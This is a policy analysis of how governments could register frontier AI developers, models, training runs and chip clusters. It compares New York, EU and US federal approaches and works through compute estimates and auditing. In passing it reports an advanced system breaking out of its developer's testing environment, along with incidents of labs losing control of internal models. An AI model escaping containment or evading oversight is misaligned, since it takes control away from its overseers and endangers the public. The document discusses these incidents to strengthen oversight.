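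Outsiders know little about how the duty has worked. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. It sets no date for the first list, and the Commission had published none by the end of 2025. The act also does not require the Commission to disclose how many notices it has received. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates training compute from public information, had counted more than thirty models above 10^25 operations by June 2025, so the Commission should have received dozens of notices by late 2026 if providers are complying. This estimate is loose because older models had until August 2027 to comply with the wider duties.

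The nearest public substitute is the list of companies that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral. The list can't replace a register because it leaves out companies such as Meta, which refused to sign in 2025 but still has to notify its models.

### Proposals to register the models themselves

The national registry that Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly proposed in 2023 would cover models as well as their developers, unlike New York's list. They saw it as a foundation for whatever rules lawmakers wanted later, since officials can't regulate models well if they don't know which ones exist.

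A year later McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, including Hadfield, turned the idea into a specification in *AI Model Registries* (2024). Developers would register a model before deploying it and report its architecture, its size, and the compute and data used in training. Each entry would be checked twice a year. The main sanction would be a court order against an unregistered model, backed by fines tied to turnover. Anyone using a model would have to check that it was registered.

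The duty on users is the best part of the proposal. It would make every customer check that a model is registered, as China has made its app stores do. A bank that buys access to a model can look up its registration number in a minute, and a developer that has to tell every corporate customer why it has no number will soon get one. But this works only for models with customers. If a company uses a model only to speed up its own research, nobody outside the company can check, and officials know least about models of this sort.

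Fines based on turnover have a similar weakness. At 4 per cent, the upper limit in the GDPR, a laboratory with $4 billion from investors and $10 million in sales would pay $400,000. Lawmakers could base fines on AI spending instead.

The twice-yearly check addresses a problem that hurt the European registers, where companies filed once and then neglected their entries. But six months is a long time for a model that its developer revises every few weeks. It would be better to require developers to update the entry whenever they make an important change, and to use the regular check to find out whether they did. Both the duty to update and the check need a definition of an important change, and a bill in Congress contains a usable one.

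In New York and California, a developer must publish a report on its own website before releasing a new or modified frontier model. The report gives the release date, intended uses, restrictions and a summary of the developer's risk assessments. Neither state keeps these descriptions in a government file, so a reader who wants to compare models has to visit each company's site, where old reports may be missing. DIGIT could fix much of this cheaply by linking to every report from its list and keeping copies.

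### Three bills in Congress

Three bills before Congress would regulate the same companies in different ways (Hashim, Irwin and Ford 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). The FRONTIER Act would register developers, the MONITOR Act would license models, and the SAFE AI Act would have government staff test them. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block a dangerous model.

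FRONTIER came out of a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the bill in July 2026, seven weeks after the draft appeared. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* describes that speed as surprising. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Hashim and colleagues report that the new version lacks Obernolte's formal support and, like the other two bills, leaves stronger state laws alone. The July version would have stopped states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports, and Trahan's office named New York's law among its targets in the *Section-by-Section Summary*.

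The registration clause in the July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), copies New York's almost word for word and requires the same information about names, addresses, owners and contacts. Developers would renew every year instead of every two years, and the penalty would be $10,000 a day. Another clause allows penalties of up to $1 million a day for breaches of the same section, so a court might have to decide which figure applied to a missing statement.

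Some small differences matter more than the penalty. The July text lacks New York's phrase about all the information that the office requires, so officials would have less room to add questions. Its registration fees would cover only the trivial cost of registration, so they could not pay for people to assess safety reports. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* makes a related criticism, and none of the bill's nine sections is about building or funding an office. However, officials would have to review every incident report and internal-use summary that a developer sent. European authorities asked in 2011 for the freedom to do nothing with their filings, so a legal duty to review these reports and summaries is an improvement, though it would not cover registration statements.

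FRONTIER also partly fixes the revenue problem. It covers developers that have started training a frontier model as well as those that have finished. It defines a large developer as one that, over the past three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The table applies the rules to four hypothetical companies that all offer their models in Europe.

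| Yearly revenue | AI spending over three years | Largest model (operations) | New York | EU | FRONTIER, July text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | $6 billion | 3 × 10^26 | Registers | Notifies | Registers |
| $100 million | $4 billion | 3 × 10^26 | No duty | Notifies | Registers |
| $10 million | $4 billion | 3 × 10^26 | No duty | Notifies | No duty |
| $2 billion | $6 billion | 5 × 10^25 | No duty | Notifies | No duty |

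The company in the third row has the same model and budget as the one in the second, but the American rules don't cover it because it has not found customers. It is hard to see why lawmakers kept a revenue test once they had a spending test, since a laboratory that can spend $4 billion has the means to complete a registration form.

Under the July text, the regulator could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. This guards against the overload that caused the European registers to fail, but it is less suited to AI, because developers keep finding ways to do more with less compute.

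Senator Adam Schiff introduced MONITOR on 3 December 2026, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say that this would in effect put the Trump administration's current practice into law. The idea of licensing predates the bill. OpenAI openly advocated it for powerful models before the political mood changed, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

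A licensing office would automatically have a list of released models, with more information about each one than a registry could demand. But developers would have to wait for approval before releasing a model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a similar proposal for a federal check before release, and warns that such a check is only as effective as the agency's capacity to keep up with releases. Sweden's Board kept up by creating a fifteen-minute procedure for ordinary cases. Officials could hardly review a frontier model that way, so if they fell behind they would have to delay releases or approve models with little review.

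SAFE AI is a discussion draft from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models against federal safety standards before the companies deployed them, internally or externally. FRONTIER and MONITOR would leave that work to independent verification organisations, private bodies licensed by the government. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that, with roughly five frontier laboratories, government testing could be both faster and more independent. The sponsors of SAFE AI describe it as a floor that states can build on (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)).

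Evaluators working inside a company would learn far more than they could from any form, so a registry would add little to SAFE AI beyond a list of the companies that should have them. The draft's main weakness is delay. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start after eighteen months. FRONTIER's registration duty would start a year after enactment. Even if Congress passed a bill in early 2027, New York would have the only register of frontier developers in force under these laws for most of that year.

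### If everyone already knows the names

The strongest objection to registering frontier developers is that regulators already know who they are. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor of FRONTIER, praised the bill for covering only a "handful of companies" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). These companies advertise their models, raise money in public and publish safety policies. Database registers were at least meant to reveal systems like the clinic computer in Hesse. A regulator would learn nothing from a list of five famous names, and New York's public list may turn out to be almost exactly that.

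The objection is right that officials know the companies' names, but they may not know which companies the law covers. Private companies need not publish their revenue, and developers often keep their training compute secret, so even an outsider who knows a company well may be unable to tell whether it passes New York's tests. A company that registers concedes that it does, so it can hardly argue later that it owes the state no safety framework or quarterly summaries. This benefit is modest, but registering is almost no burden on the company.

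Unreleased models are the bigger gap. Companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, and may never release some. In September 2026 a coalition led by groups such as Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) told Senate leaders that neither lawmakers nor the public had meaningful insight into what these models could do, and that companies had not been fully open about incidents in which they lost control of them. The coalition was campaigning for mandatory rules, so it had reason to put the point strongly. But Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican co-sponsor of FRONTIER, had made a similar complaint in July, days after an advanced system broke out of its developer's testing environment. Nobody outside the companies can say how many other incidents did not become public.

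A statement under section 1428 would not have helped, because it doesn't mention models. New York's quarterly summaries might have helped. They cover "any assessment" of risk from internal use, which could suggest that a developer with no assessment has nothing to send. The law closes most of that gap by making large developers publish a framework that explains how they assess this risk, and the attorney general can fine a company for not following its own framework. But the act does not explicitly require the summary to name each model or compare it with the ones on sale.

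FRONTIER's July text has the same quarterly summary and would require incident reports to state whether the incident involved internal use. For the largest developers, those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, an outside verifier would also report on internal and released models at least every six months. SAFE AI goes furthest, requiring tests before internal deployment. MONITOR would require approval before release, so a company could use a model privately without approval unless another part of the bill applies.

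It is unclear whether the EU's AI Act covers models that developers use only internally. Its preamble says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, even where internal use would exempt an ordinary model. But the act excludes research and development done before a model goes on the market. If a developer uses an unreleased model every day to write its software, it could call this development, while the Commission could consider the model to be in service. The early notice that Article 52 requires will help the Commission only if companies also consider such models to be in service.

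Ownership is the only subject that New York's form covers better than public sources do. Press reports often identify a private developer's large investors, but they can be wrong and rarely include percentages or later sales. Officials could learn from the file whether a foreign government's fund held 6 per cent of a laboratory. It is less certain that the public could. The law keeps contact details off the published list, which would be unnecessary if the list contained only names. The office may therefore be free to publish owners too, but the section does not require it to.

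Filings also go out of date. New York's rule on updating is stricter than most European ones were, and FRONTIER would require the developer to renew no later than the day of a material change. But the reported facts are addresses, owners and telephone numbers, so a company could train a model ten times larger than its last one and have no reason to update its statement.

Changes to models fall under other rules, which apply at release. FRONTIER's July text contains the definition that the registry proposals need. It defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a model is deployed that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk, such as releasing its weights (its parameters), letting customers fine-tune it or adding a feature. The developer would have to publish a new report after each one. The test is sensible because it excludes routine updates. However, the developer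 would first judge whether a change calls for a new assessment, so regulators would have to write criteria that limit its discretion.

| What outsiders lack | New York | EU, Article 52 | FRONTIER, July text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models used only inside the company | Quarterly risk summary, confidential | Unclear | Quarterly risk summary; outside verifier for the largest developers |
| Owners | Holders of 5 per cent or more if private | Not requested | Same as New York |
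| New or changed models | Public report at release | Notice for each new model above the threshold | Public report at release or substantial modification |
| Developers with little revenue | Not registered, but must report incidents | Must notify | Not registered, but must report incidents |

The first and last rows show where a list of famous companies would be most misleading. Officials are least likely to have heard of a developer with plenty of investor money, a very large model and nothing to sell. It wouldn't appear on New York's register, it has no customers to ask whether its model is registered, and it might tell the Commission that it has not put a model on the European market. But the company that rented or sold it the chips would know roughly how many it was using and for how long.

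## Registering training runs and computing clusters

An official can estimate a model's training compute, the quantity that triggers filing in New York and the EU, from how many chips the developer used, how fast they ran and for how long. The estimate is rough, but a bigger problem is that developers get a better model out of the same compute each year, so a threshold that covered the best models when lawmakers chose it can soon miss some of them.

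### Counting the operations

In Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, training compute means the number of operations needed to train the final version of a system. Epoch AI uses two methods to estimate it. The hardware method needs four figures:

training compute = number of chips × time × peak speed of each chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the average share of its peak speed that a chip achieves. It is well below 100 per cent because chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another. Epoch AI applied the method to iGPT-L, an image model that OpenAI trained in 2020. OpenAI had disclosed that training took about 2,500 V100-days, the work that one V100 chip does in 2,500 days. Multiplying 2,500 days by 86,400 seconds in a day, a peak speed of 1.25 × 10^14 operations per second and an assumed utilisation of 30 per cent gives 8.1 × 10^21 operations.

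The other method counts arithmetic operations. As Sevilla, Heim and colleagues explain, a model performs about two operations per parameter to process one token (a word or part of a word), and learning from the result brings the total to about six. A model with 500 billion parameters that trains on 30 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 5 × 10^11 × 3 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^25 operations. Many large models activate only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count.

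Near a threshold, the assumed utilisation can decide whether a company has to file. Suppose a developer uses 50,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, for 90 days. At the 30 per cent utilisation that Sevilla and colleagues suggest for language models, the run comes to about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, above New York's threshold. At 25 per cent, which another honest engineer could easily assume, it comes to 9.7 × 10^25, below the threshold.

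They could also disagree about what to count. *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026), a guide to compute accounting, distinguishes the useful operations in a run from all the operations that the chips execute, including redundant work such as recalculating intermediate results, which developers often do to save memory. A registration form should specify which figure it requires, or companies near the threshold will report the smaller one.

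### Fine-tuning and other later training

New York modelled its definition of a frontier model on California's, which counts the compute used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification by the developer. A model can therefore pass the threshold long after its main run ends. If the first run took 8 × 10^25 operations and later reinforcement learning took 3 × 10^25, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, which is over the threshold. A registry that collected compute figures only at the start would have recorded the model as below it.

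California also counts only the compute that a company has used or intends to use itself when deciding whether it is a frontier developer. If a start-up uses 10^22 operations to adapt somebody else's frontier model, the 10^26 operations used to train the original do not count toward the start-up's total. This keeps out the many small firms that could otherwise swamp a registry, as car dealers have swamped the EU's register for fluorinated gases.

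The EU also counts compute cumulatively. The preamble to the AI Act includes compute used to generate synthetic data, meaning training examples produced by a model. California's definition doesn't mention synthetic data, so a developer that used 3 × 10^25 operations to produce it would have to include them in its EU total but could argue for leaving them out in California.

Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that adapts someone else's model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, that means more than 10^25. Few companies will come close, so the rule spares ordinary customers, but it can miss a modification that uses little compute yet removes a model's safeguards. The guidelines allow either estimation method if the provider believes the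 result is accurate to within 30 per cent.

### Executive Order 14110

The US government was the first to require reports based on these quantities. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring them. Companies developing or planning to develop powerful general-purpose models had to report their training activities, their protection of the models against theft and the results of their safety tests. Anyone who acquired or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

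Until the department wrote its own definitions, the duty for models applied to those trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if they were trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. The duty for clusters applied to machines in a single data centre connected at over 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for AI training.

The reporting thresholds for training runs and for clusters did not fit together well. A cluster at the threshold would have about 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second. Companies did not have to report a cluster half that size, yet at a third of its peak speed it could complete a reportable run of 10^26 operations in about ten weeks. Officials would have had only the company's own report of such a run to rely on.

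Biden had no new statute to rely on, so his executive order used the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government gather information from industry for national defence. In January 2024 the White House announced that it had used the act to compel developers to report. The Commerce Department ran a pilot survey that year and proposed a permanent rule in September.

Under the proposal, companies would notify the department every quarter if they had carried out a training run or acquired a cluster above the thresholds, or planned to do so within six months. Officials would then send questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. After its first report, a company would have to send updates or confirmations in later quarters, so that officials could tell "nothing to report" from a missed deadline. The department thought that no more than 15 companies passed the thresholds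 and estimated the total burden at about 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours each for 15 companies. That is far more than New York's form will take.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, ending the duty after less than fifteen months and before the department had finalized the rule.

The federal government did not publish how many reports it received, which companies sent them or what officials did with them, and the Defense Production Act protects confidential business information. Outsiders believe that the first model trained with more than 10^26 operations was xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, so the reports probably dealt mostly with plans and clusters. There is no public evidence on whether the reports led anyone to do something useful.

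The American reporting duties were vulnerable because they rested on an executive order. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, treated them as a first step that governments could strengthen over time, perhaps until regulators approved training runs in advance. Four months later, the president revoked the order. New York's register and the EU's notices rest on legislation, which is harder to undo.

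### How a fixed threshold ages

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer operations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that the number needed falls by a factor of about six each year. At that rate, a capability that needs 10^26 operations today would need 10^26 / 6^t after t years. The table applies this rate to the cluster of 100,000 chips, running at a third of its peak speed, and to a customer who pays an assumed $2 per chip-hour at 30 per cent utilisation.

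| Years later | Operations for the same capability | Time on the 100,000-chip cluster | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 35 days | $185 million |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 6 days | $31 million |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 23 hours | $5 million |

The same capability falls below the EU's threshold of 10^25 after about fifteen months.

Even models at the frontier can now fall below New York's threshold. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), reports that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with under 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates of their compute have typically been too high. Many of those estimates use the same kinds of calculation as those above, so outsiders' lists of large models are weak evidence that a company has failed to file.

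The pseudonymous writer backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, notes that Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning, and sees bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring compute. One such proposal, Plan A, would make algorithmic advances public on the assumption that governments were monitoring every cluster large enough to exploit them. If a much smaller cluster is enough, this assumption fails sooner than expected.

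Replying to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov noted that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more than 10^26 operations. He also argued that the damage to such agreements depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities require. He guesses that techniques new in 2026 cut the compute needed to about a third, so a model that would have taken 3 × 10^26 operations without them would still take 10^26. These are one commenter's guesses, but his reasoning is right. A compute trigger is useful for as long as the abilities that worry officials take a lot of compute.

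Models below the threshold are a limited problem for New York's list of developers, because a company with enough revenue must register if it has trained even one model above it. They are a bigger problem for duties attached to individual models. The state laws require a developer to publish a report before releasing a frontier model, so a developer could release a smaller but more capable model without publishing one.

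A fixed compute threshold can also become too broad over time. Epoch AI found that the compute used in frontier training runs had grown about 4.2-fold a year, as chips became faster, companies used more of them and runs lasted longer. If that growth continues, more companies will cross any fixed threshold each year, including some far behind the leaders. The EU lets such companies contest their classification, but New York's definition has no such exception.

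Lawmakers could lower the threshold every year as training becomes more efficient, but not for long. After two years, the register would have to cover anyone able to spend about $5 million on a training run. That includes a great many companies, and registering them all would recreate the volume of filings that overwhelmed the European authorities. A compute register can give early warning of the first few models with a new ability, but it can't track everyone who later acquires that ability cheaply.

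### Triggers based on capability, spending or revenue

A trigger based on capability would cover a dangerous model however little compute it took to train, but officials would learn about such a model late. Belfield points out that developers often discover what a system can do only after training or even after release, which is why governments chose compute as a proxy.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a measure that is available earlier, pretraining loss. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based partly on this loss and not to cross them until they can monitor their models better. The loss could also trigger a filing.

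Measurements of loss have shown a change that a count of operations might have missed. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) used OpenAI's figures for 13 models and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster.

But loss is a poor legal definition. OpenAI measured it on a dataset from its own codebase, so another company's figure would be comparable only if it used the same text. Loss also misses improvements that come after pretraining, as Kaplan notes. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) adds that companies could game it. For example, a developer could train an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would predict ordinary text badly, so it would look weaker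 than it was.

Spending is easier to check because accountants already record it. According to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The FRONTIER Act's July text uses a threshold of $1 billion in AI spending over three years, and Anthropic now spends that much in about ten days. A spending test also includes the experiments and failed runs that a compute count for the final model leaves out. It works less well for companies that make their own chips or receive computing time from an investor, because someone has to assign a price to those chips or that computing time.

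| Trigger | When officials can know | Main way to miss a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before the run, from the plan | Efficient training below the line |
| Capability | After pretraining at the earliest, often after release | Weak tests, or a model trained to look worse |
| Spending | From budgets and accounts | A cheap run, or compute that a partner supplies |
| Revenue | From last year's accounts | A laboratory with no customers |

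Revenue is the weakest of these tests because it measures how well a company sells its models. A registry that has to choose would catch more of the companies that matter by registering those that reach either the compute or the spending threshold than by using one threshold alone. Both tests would miss a run only if it cost little and used little compute, and by the time such a run is possible, the ability in question may be widely available.

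### Lists of clusters, cloud customers and chips

A register of training runs depends on developers reporting their own runs. Cloud companies, chip makers and the owners of data centres could each supply an independent record, and they have much less reason to hide a customer's run than the customer does.

Cloud companies are the obvious place to begin. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those that trained large AI models with potential for malicious cyber activity. Banks have a similar duty to know their customers. A provider can easily see how many chips a customer uses and for how long, but not necessarily what the chips compute. A customer can also divide its work among several providers, or rent through companies with different names. If all the providers reported to one office, its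 staff could add up each customer's use, although they would have the same trouble matching names as the researchers who compared data broker registers.

Clusters are becoming even harder to hide. Belfield cites a projection that by 2030 a single training run could use 2 × 10^29 operations and a data centre drawing 5 gigawatts, as much power as a city of a million people. Outsiders already compile lists of clusters from public information. When an owner doesn't disclose a cluster's cost, Epoch AI estimates it from the type, number and public prices of its chips, allows for networking and takes off 15 per cent for a bulk discount. An official with a list like this could ask why a cluster on it wasn't registered.

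A fixed threshold for registering clusters becomes outdated as chips get faster. Epoch AI estimates that the chips used in frontier training runs get about 1.4 times faster each year. At that rate, a cluster that needed 100,000 chips to reach 10^20 operations per second would need only about 50,000 two years later. Data centres built to answer customers' questions would then also pass the threshold and fill the register.

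A chip register would track each chip from the factory onward. Belfield suggests first giving every advanced chip a unique number, then recording each change of ownership and checking samples at random. The supply chain suits this because many of its steps have only one to three companies in the world, whereas each item of equipment on the nuclear suppliers' control list has six to 59 manufacturers.

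Random checks can detect missing chips with a small sample. Suppose a company has registered 100,000 chips and secretly moved 5 per cent of them elsewhere. An inspector who asks to see 60 chips, picked at random by serial number, has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing, since 0.95^60 is about 0.05. If only 1 per cent were missing, she would need to ask for about 300 to have the same chance.

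The missing chips matter more as training becomes more efficient. At 30 per cent utilisation, 5,000 diverted chips would take more than two years to perform 10^26 operations. After two years of efficiency gains, the same capability would require only 2.8 × 10^24 operations, which those chips could perform in about three weeks. Inspectors would therefore have to look for ever smaller diversions.

A trusted server could also check roughly where a chip is by sending it a message and timing the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a reply after 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply to make a chip seem further away, but cannot make it seem closer. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would require location checks for advanced chips that American companies export.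 The checks would cover chips sold earlier only if their makers could add the function with new software.

Belfield also describes an international version, in which an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would check that countries supervised their frontier developers. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, only countries that passed could import the most advanced chips. This would give governments a strong reason to take part, but only if they couldn't make such chips themselves. Belfield concedes that the case for all of these institutions would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly or if developers could spread training over many sites, and algorithms have since improved a great deal.

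### Checking a declared run

Suppose the developer with 50,000 chips declares a 90-day run of 9.7 × 10^25 operations, just under New York's threshold. If the chips were rented, the cloud bill would show 108 million chip-hours, enough for about 3.9 × 10^26 operations at full speed. The run could therefore have been four times as large as declared. To determine its actual size, an official would need the utilisation records or the number of parameters and tokens.

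Lawmakers could avoid much of this argument by basing the trigger on chip-hours multiplied by peak speed, because a developer can more easily dispute its utilisation than the chip-hours it was billed for. The law would still need to specify the number format, since chips run faster with less precise numbers. Nesov notes that older Nvidia chips are about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with a common 16-bit format, and that the new Rubin chips are 4.4 times as fast.

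Electricity use provides another check on the number of chips declared. A chip of this class uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the servers and cooling, so 50,000 of them would draw about 70 megawatts. If the developer had declared only 10,000 chips, the expected draw would be about 14 megawatts. The grid operator has data on the site's power use and no stake in the result. But the meter would not show whether the chips were training a model or serving customers.

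*Estimating LLM training FLOPs on the Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* describes a prototype that uses more detailed readings of a chip's power and utilisation to estimate the operations in a training run, without access to the developer's code or data. It ran on one small circuit board, not in a data centre whose owner might be trying to deceive the inspector. Belfield mentions sending cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips, which also protects secrets. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run or with something else.

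Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company keep a log for auditors of all its compute in chip-hours, with the type of work, user, chip and model for each job. The log is meant to verify that companies have slowed down, so it separates research that improves capabilities from work such as serving customers. In their example, capabilities research takes 66 per cent of a company's compute normally and 20 per cent during a slowdown. A company could cheat by mislabelling jobs. Dean and Larsen think their basic method is too weak to withstand this, but that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent.

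An error of 6 per cent is small enough for measuring a slowdown, but it could hide a training run. Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter is equivalent to about $40 billion a year. If all of it bought chips at the assumed $2 an hour and 30 per cent utilisation, it would pay for about 2 × 10^28 operations. Six per cent of that is 1.3 × 10^27, enough for thirteen runs at New York's threshold of 10^26. The price is a guess and part of the spending goes on other things, but even if this estimate is ten times too high, one run could still go unnoticed.

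At the largest companies, then, someone probably has to look at individual jobs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how the company divides its compute and describes a plan to give outside evaluators about as much access as its internal risk assessors have. They could compare a registered run with the job logs. The arrangement is voluntary, so Anthropic chooses the evaluators and could end it. In California, a group of experts has recommended mandatory independent testing at every stage of training, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Testers could not do this without knowing when a run starts, so a register of training runs would be a practical first step.

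### Training on several sites and using more compute per answer

Developers can train one model at several sites at once. Ordinary training requires very fast connections because the chips constantly exchange updates. DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, lets each group of chips work alone for many steps before the groups combine results, so slower connections between sites are enough.

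The federal threshold for reporting a cluster was 10^20 operations per second in a single data centre. Ten sites with 10,000 chips each would have had that capacity together, but none would have had to report, because each had only a tenth of it. If slow connections between the sites cut their speed from the usual third of peak to a sixth, they would still finish a run of 10^26 operations in about ten weeks. The developer would have to report the run, but an inspector would find no large cluster to suggest it had happened. A cluster rule that counted all the chips under common ownership or rental would partly solve this.

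Developers can also improve a model's results without adding much to its training count, by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. Producing a token takes about two operations for each active parameter, so the model with 500 billion parameters uses about 10^18 operations to write a million tokens. A hundred million attempts of that length would take 10^26 operations, as many as a frontier training run, but they would count only if the developer trained on the results. Two developers with identical training figures could therefore have systems of very different strength, depending on how many chips each used to run them.

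A smaller model can also learn from a larger one's answers, a technique called distillation. Its developer benefits from the larger model's training without having to count that compute in its own total. If the developer generated the answers itself, the EU would count the compute used to generate them toward the total, as synthetic data, but a company that bought answers from a competitor could report only its own training run.

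A cluster register would be more useful here because it would cover chips whether they were used to train models or to run them. An owner with enough chips for millions of long attempts would appear on the list even if it had never done a large training run. So would a company that has that many chips only because it serves many customers.

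## A frontier AI registry worked through with numbers

Lawmakers who wanted a registry for frontier AI could borrow the parts that worked in earlier regimes and leave out those that produced only paperwork. Such a registry could have a narrow trigger and require a developer to file three times for each important model: at the start of training, before its staff begin to use the model, and before release. The developer would also confirm its details once a year. The numbers of developers, filings and hours in this example are invented, so readers can substitute their own.

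### Who has to file

A company would join the registry when it started a training run of more than 10^26 operations or had spent $1 billion on AI over three years. It would then file for every model that it expected to be its most capable in an important area such as programming or biology, however little compute the model needed. A compute threshold alone would miss too many models. Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations. In *AI Model Registries*, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) similarly suggest that developers group their models into families and keep information up to date only for the most capable ones.

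Sweden, Britain and Ukraine started with triggers that covered almost every organisation, and their offices soon fell behind. A narrow trigger, however, can miss new developers as training becomes more efficient. Both thresholds would therefore lapse after two years unless the office renewed or changed them and published its reasons. From 2028, New York's office must write a yearly report that includes any changes to the law it recommends, according to the text published by the New York State Senate. But the office may recommend no changes, and legislators can ignore any it does recommend, much as British governments delayed acting on the Data Protection Registrar's recommendations.

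Officials who set their own threshold might lower it until it covered more companies than they could supervise. The law could prevent this by tying the threshold to staffing. If a careful reading of a filing takes 40 hours and a full-time reader works 1,600 hours a year, the office could accept at most 40 filings per reader each year.

If researchers found an unregistered model as capable as the registered ones, and the rules had never required its developer to file, the trigger would have failed. It would also be a bad sign if officials renewed the same two thresholds every two years with the same one-sentence explanation.

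### When to file

The short filing at the start of training would give the site, the number and type of chips, the planned number of operations and the expected dates. Inspectors can check these details against a cloud bill or an electricity meter, whereas European officials could do little with a stated purpose such as "education". New York's law already covers a company that has only "initiated the training" of a frontier model, and it counts the compute that the company "intends to use". But the registration statement does not include the planned training run.

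In 2011 the Article 29 Working Party advised organisations to notify risky processing before it started, or as soon as possible afterwards, and expected them to have analysed the risks by then. An AI developer can't analyse the risks at the start of a training run because it doesn't yet know what the model will be able to do, so its risk assessment belongs in the filing it makes before using the model internally.

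Developers may object that their plans change as they restart, extend or abandon runs. If every change risked a fine, they would file ranges too wide to be useful. The registry would therefore let developers revise their plans during a run and require a new filing only if the planned compute doubled. If they still filed ranges like "10^26 to 10^28 operations", the filings would be as useless as the old lists of purposes.

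Internal use needs a careful definition, since engineers try out half-trained models every day. The registry could base it on New York's law, which requires large developers to explain how they review their risk assessments before they deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". Developers already have to make a decision at that point, and the registry would require a filing two weeks before the decision took effect.

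A company could avoid the duty by never calling its own use extensive, just as controllers under the GDPR can avoid consulting the authority by deciding that little risk remains. A fixed rule would close this gap by applying the duty as soon as anyone outside the team that trains and tests the model could use it for ordinary work.

Two weeks is a long time in this industry, and companies would complain. But they could run their final tests during that time and would not have to wait for permission. A developer that filed before releasing a model but not before using it internally would probably have skipped a step, and officials could spot this from the dates.

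### What to send

The registry would collect documents that developers already write. The European authorities wanted this in 2011, and the Working Party thought a link should be enough for anything already public. New York also lets a developer meet its duty to publish a report on a new model by including the information in a system card, the account of tests and safeguards that companies often release with a model. Some developers keep other useful records. Anthropic, for example, has published figures on how much of its AI research is done by AI systems and how well its staff can oversee AI agents.

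New York developers may black out trade secrets and security details in the documents they publish, but must explain each redaction and keep the full text for five years. A registry could ask for the full text, so developers would have to write almost nothing new for the confidential file.

Documents from different companies are hard to compare because each company tests its models in its own way. McKernon and colleagues list eleven kinds of information that a registry should hold, including a description of security measures. European authorities found that field the least useful on their forms, and a general description would be no more useful for AI. The registry would therefore have eight fields: the developer, model, site, chips, compute, dates, completed tests and a contact person. Readers would find everything else in the attached documents.

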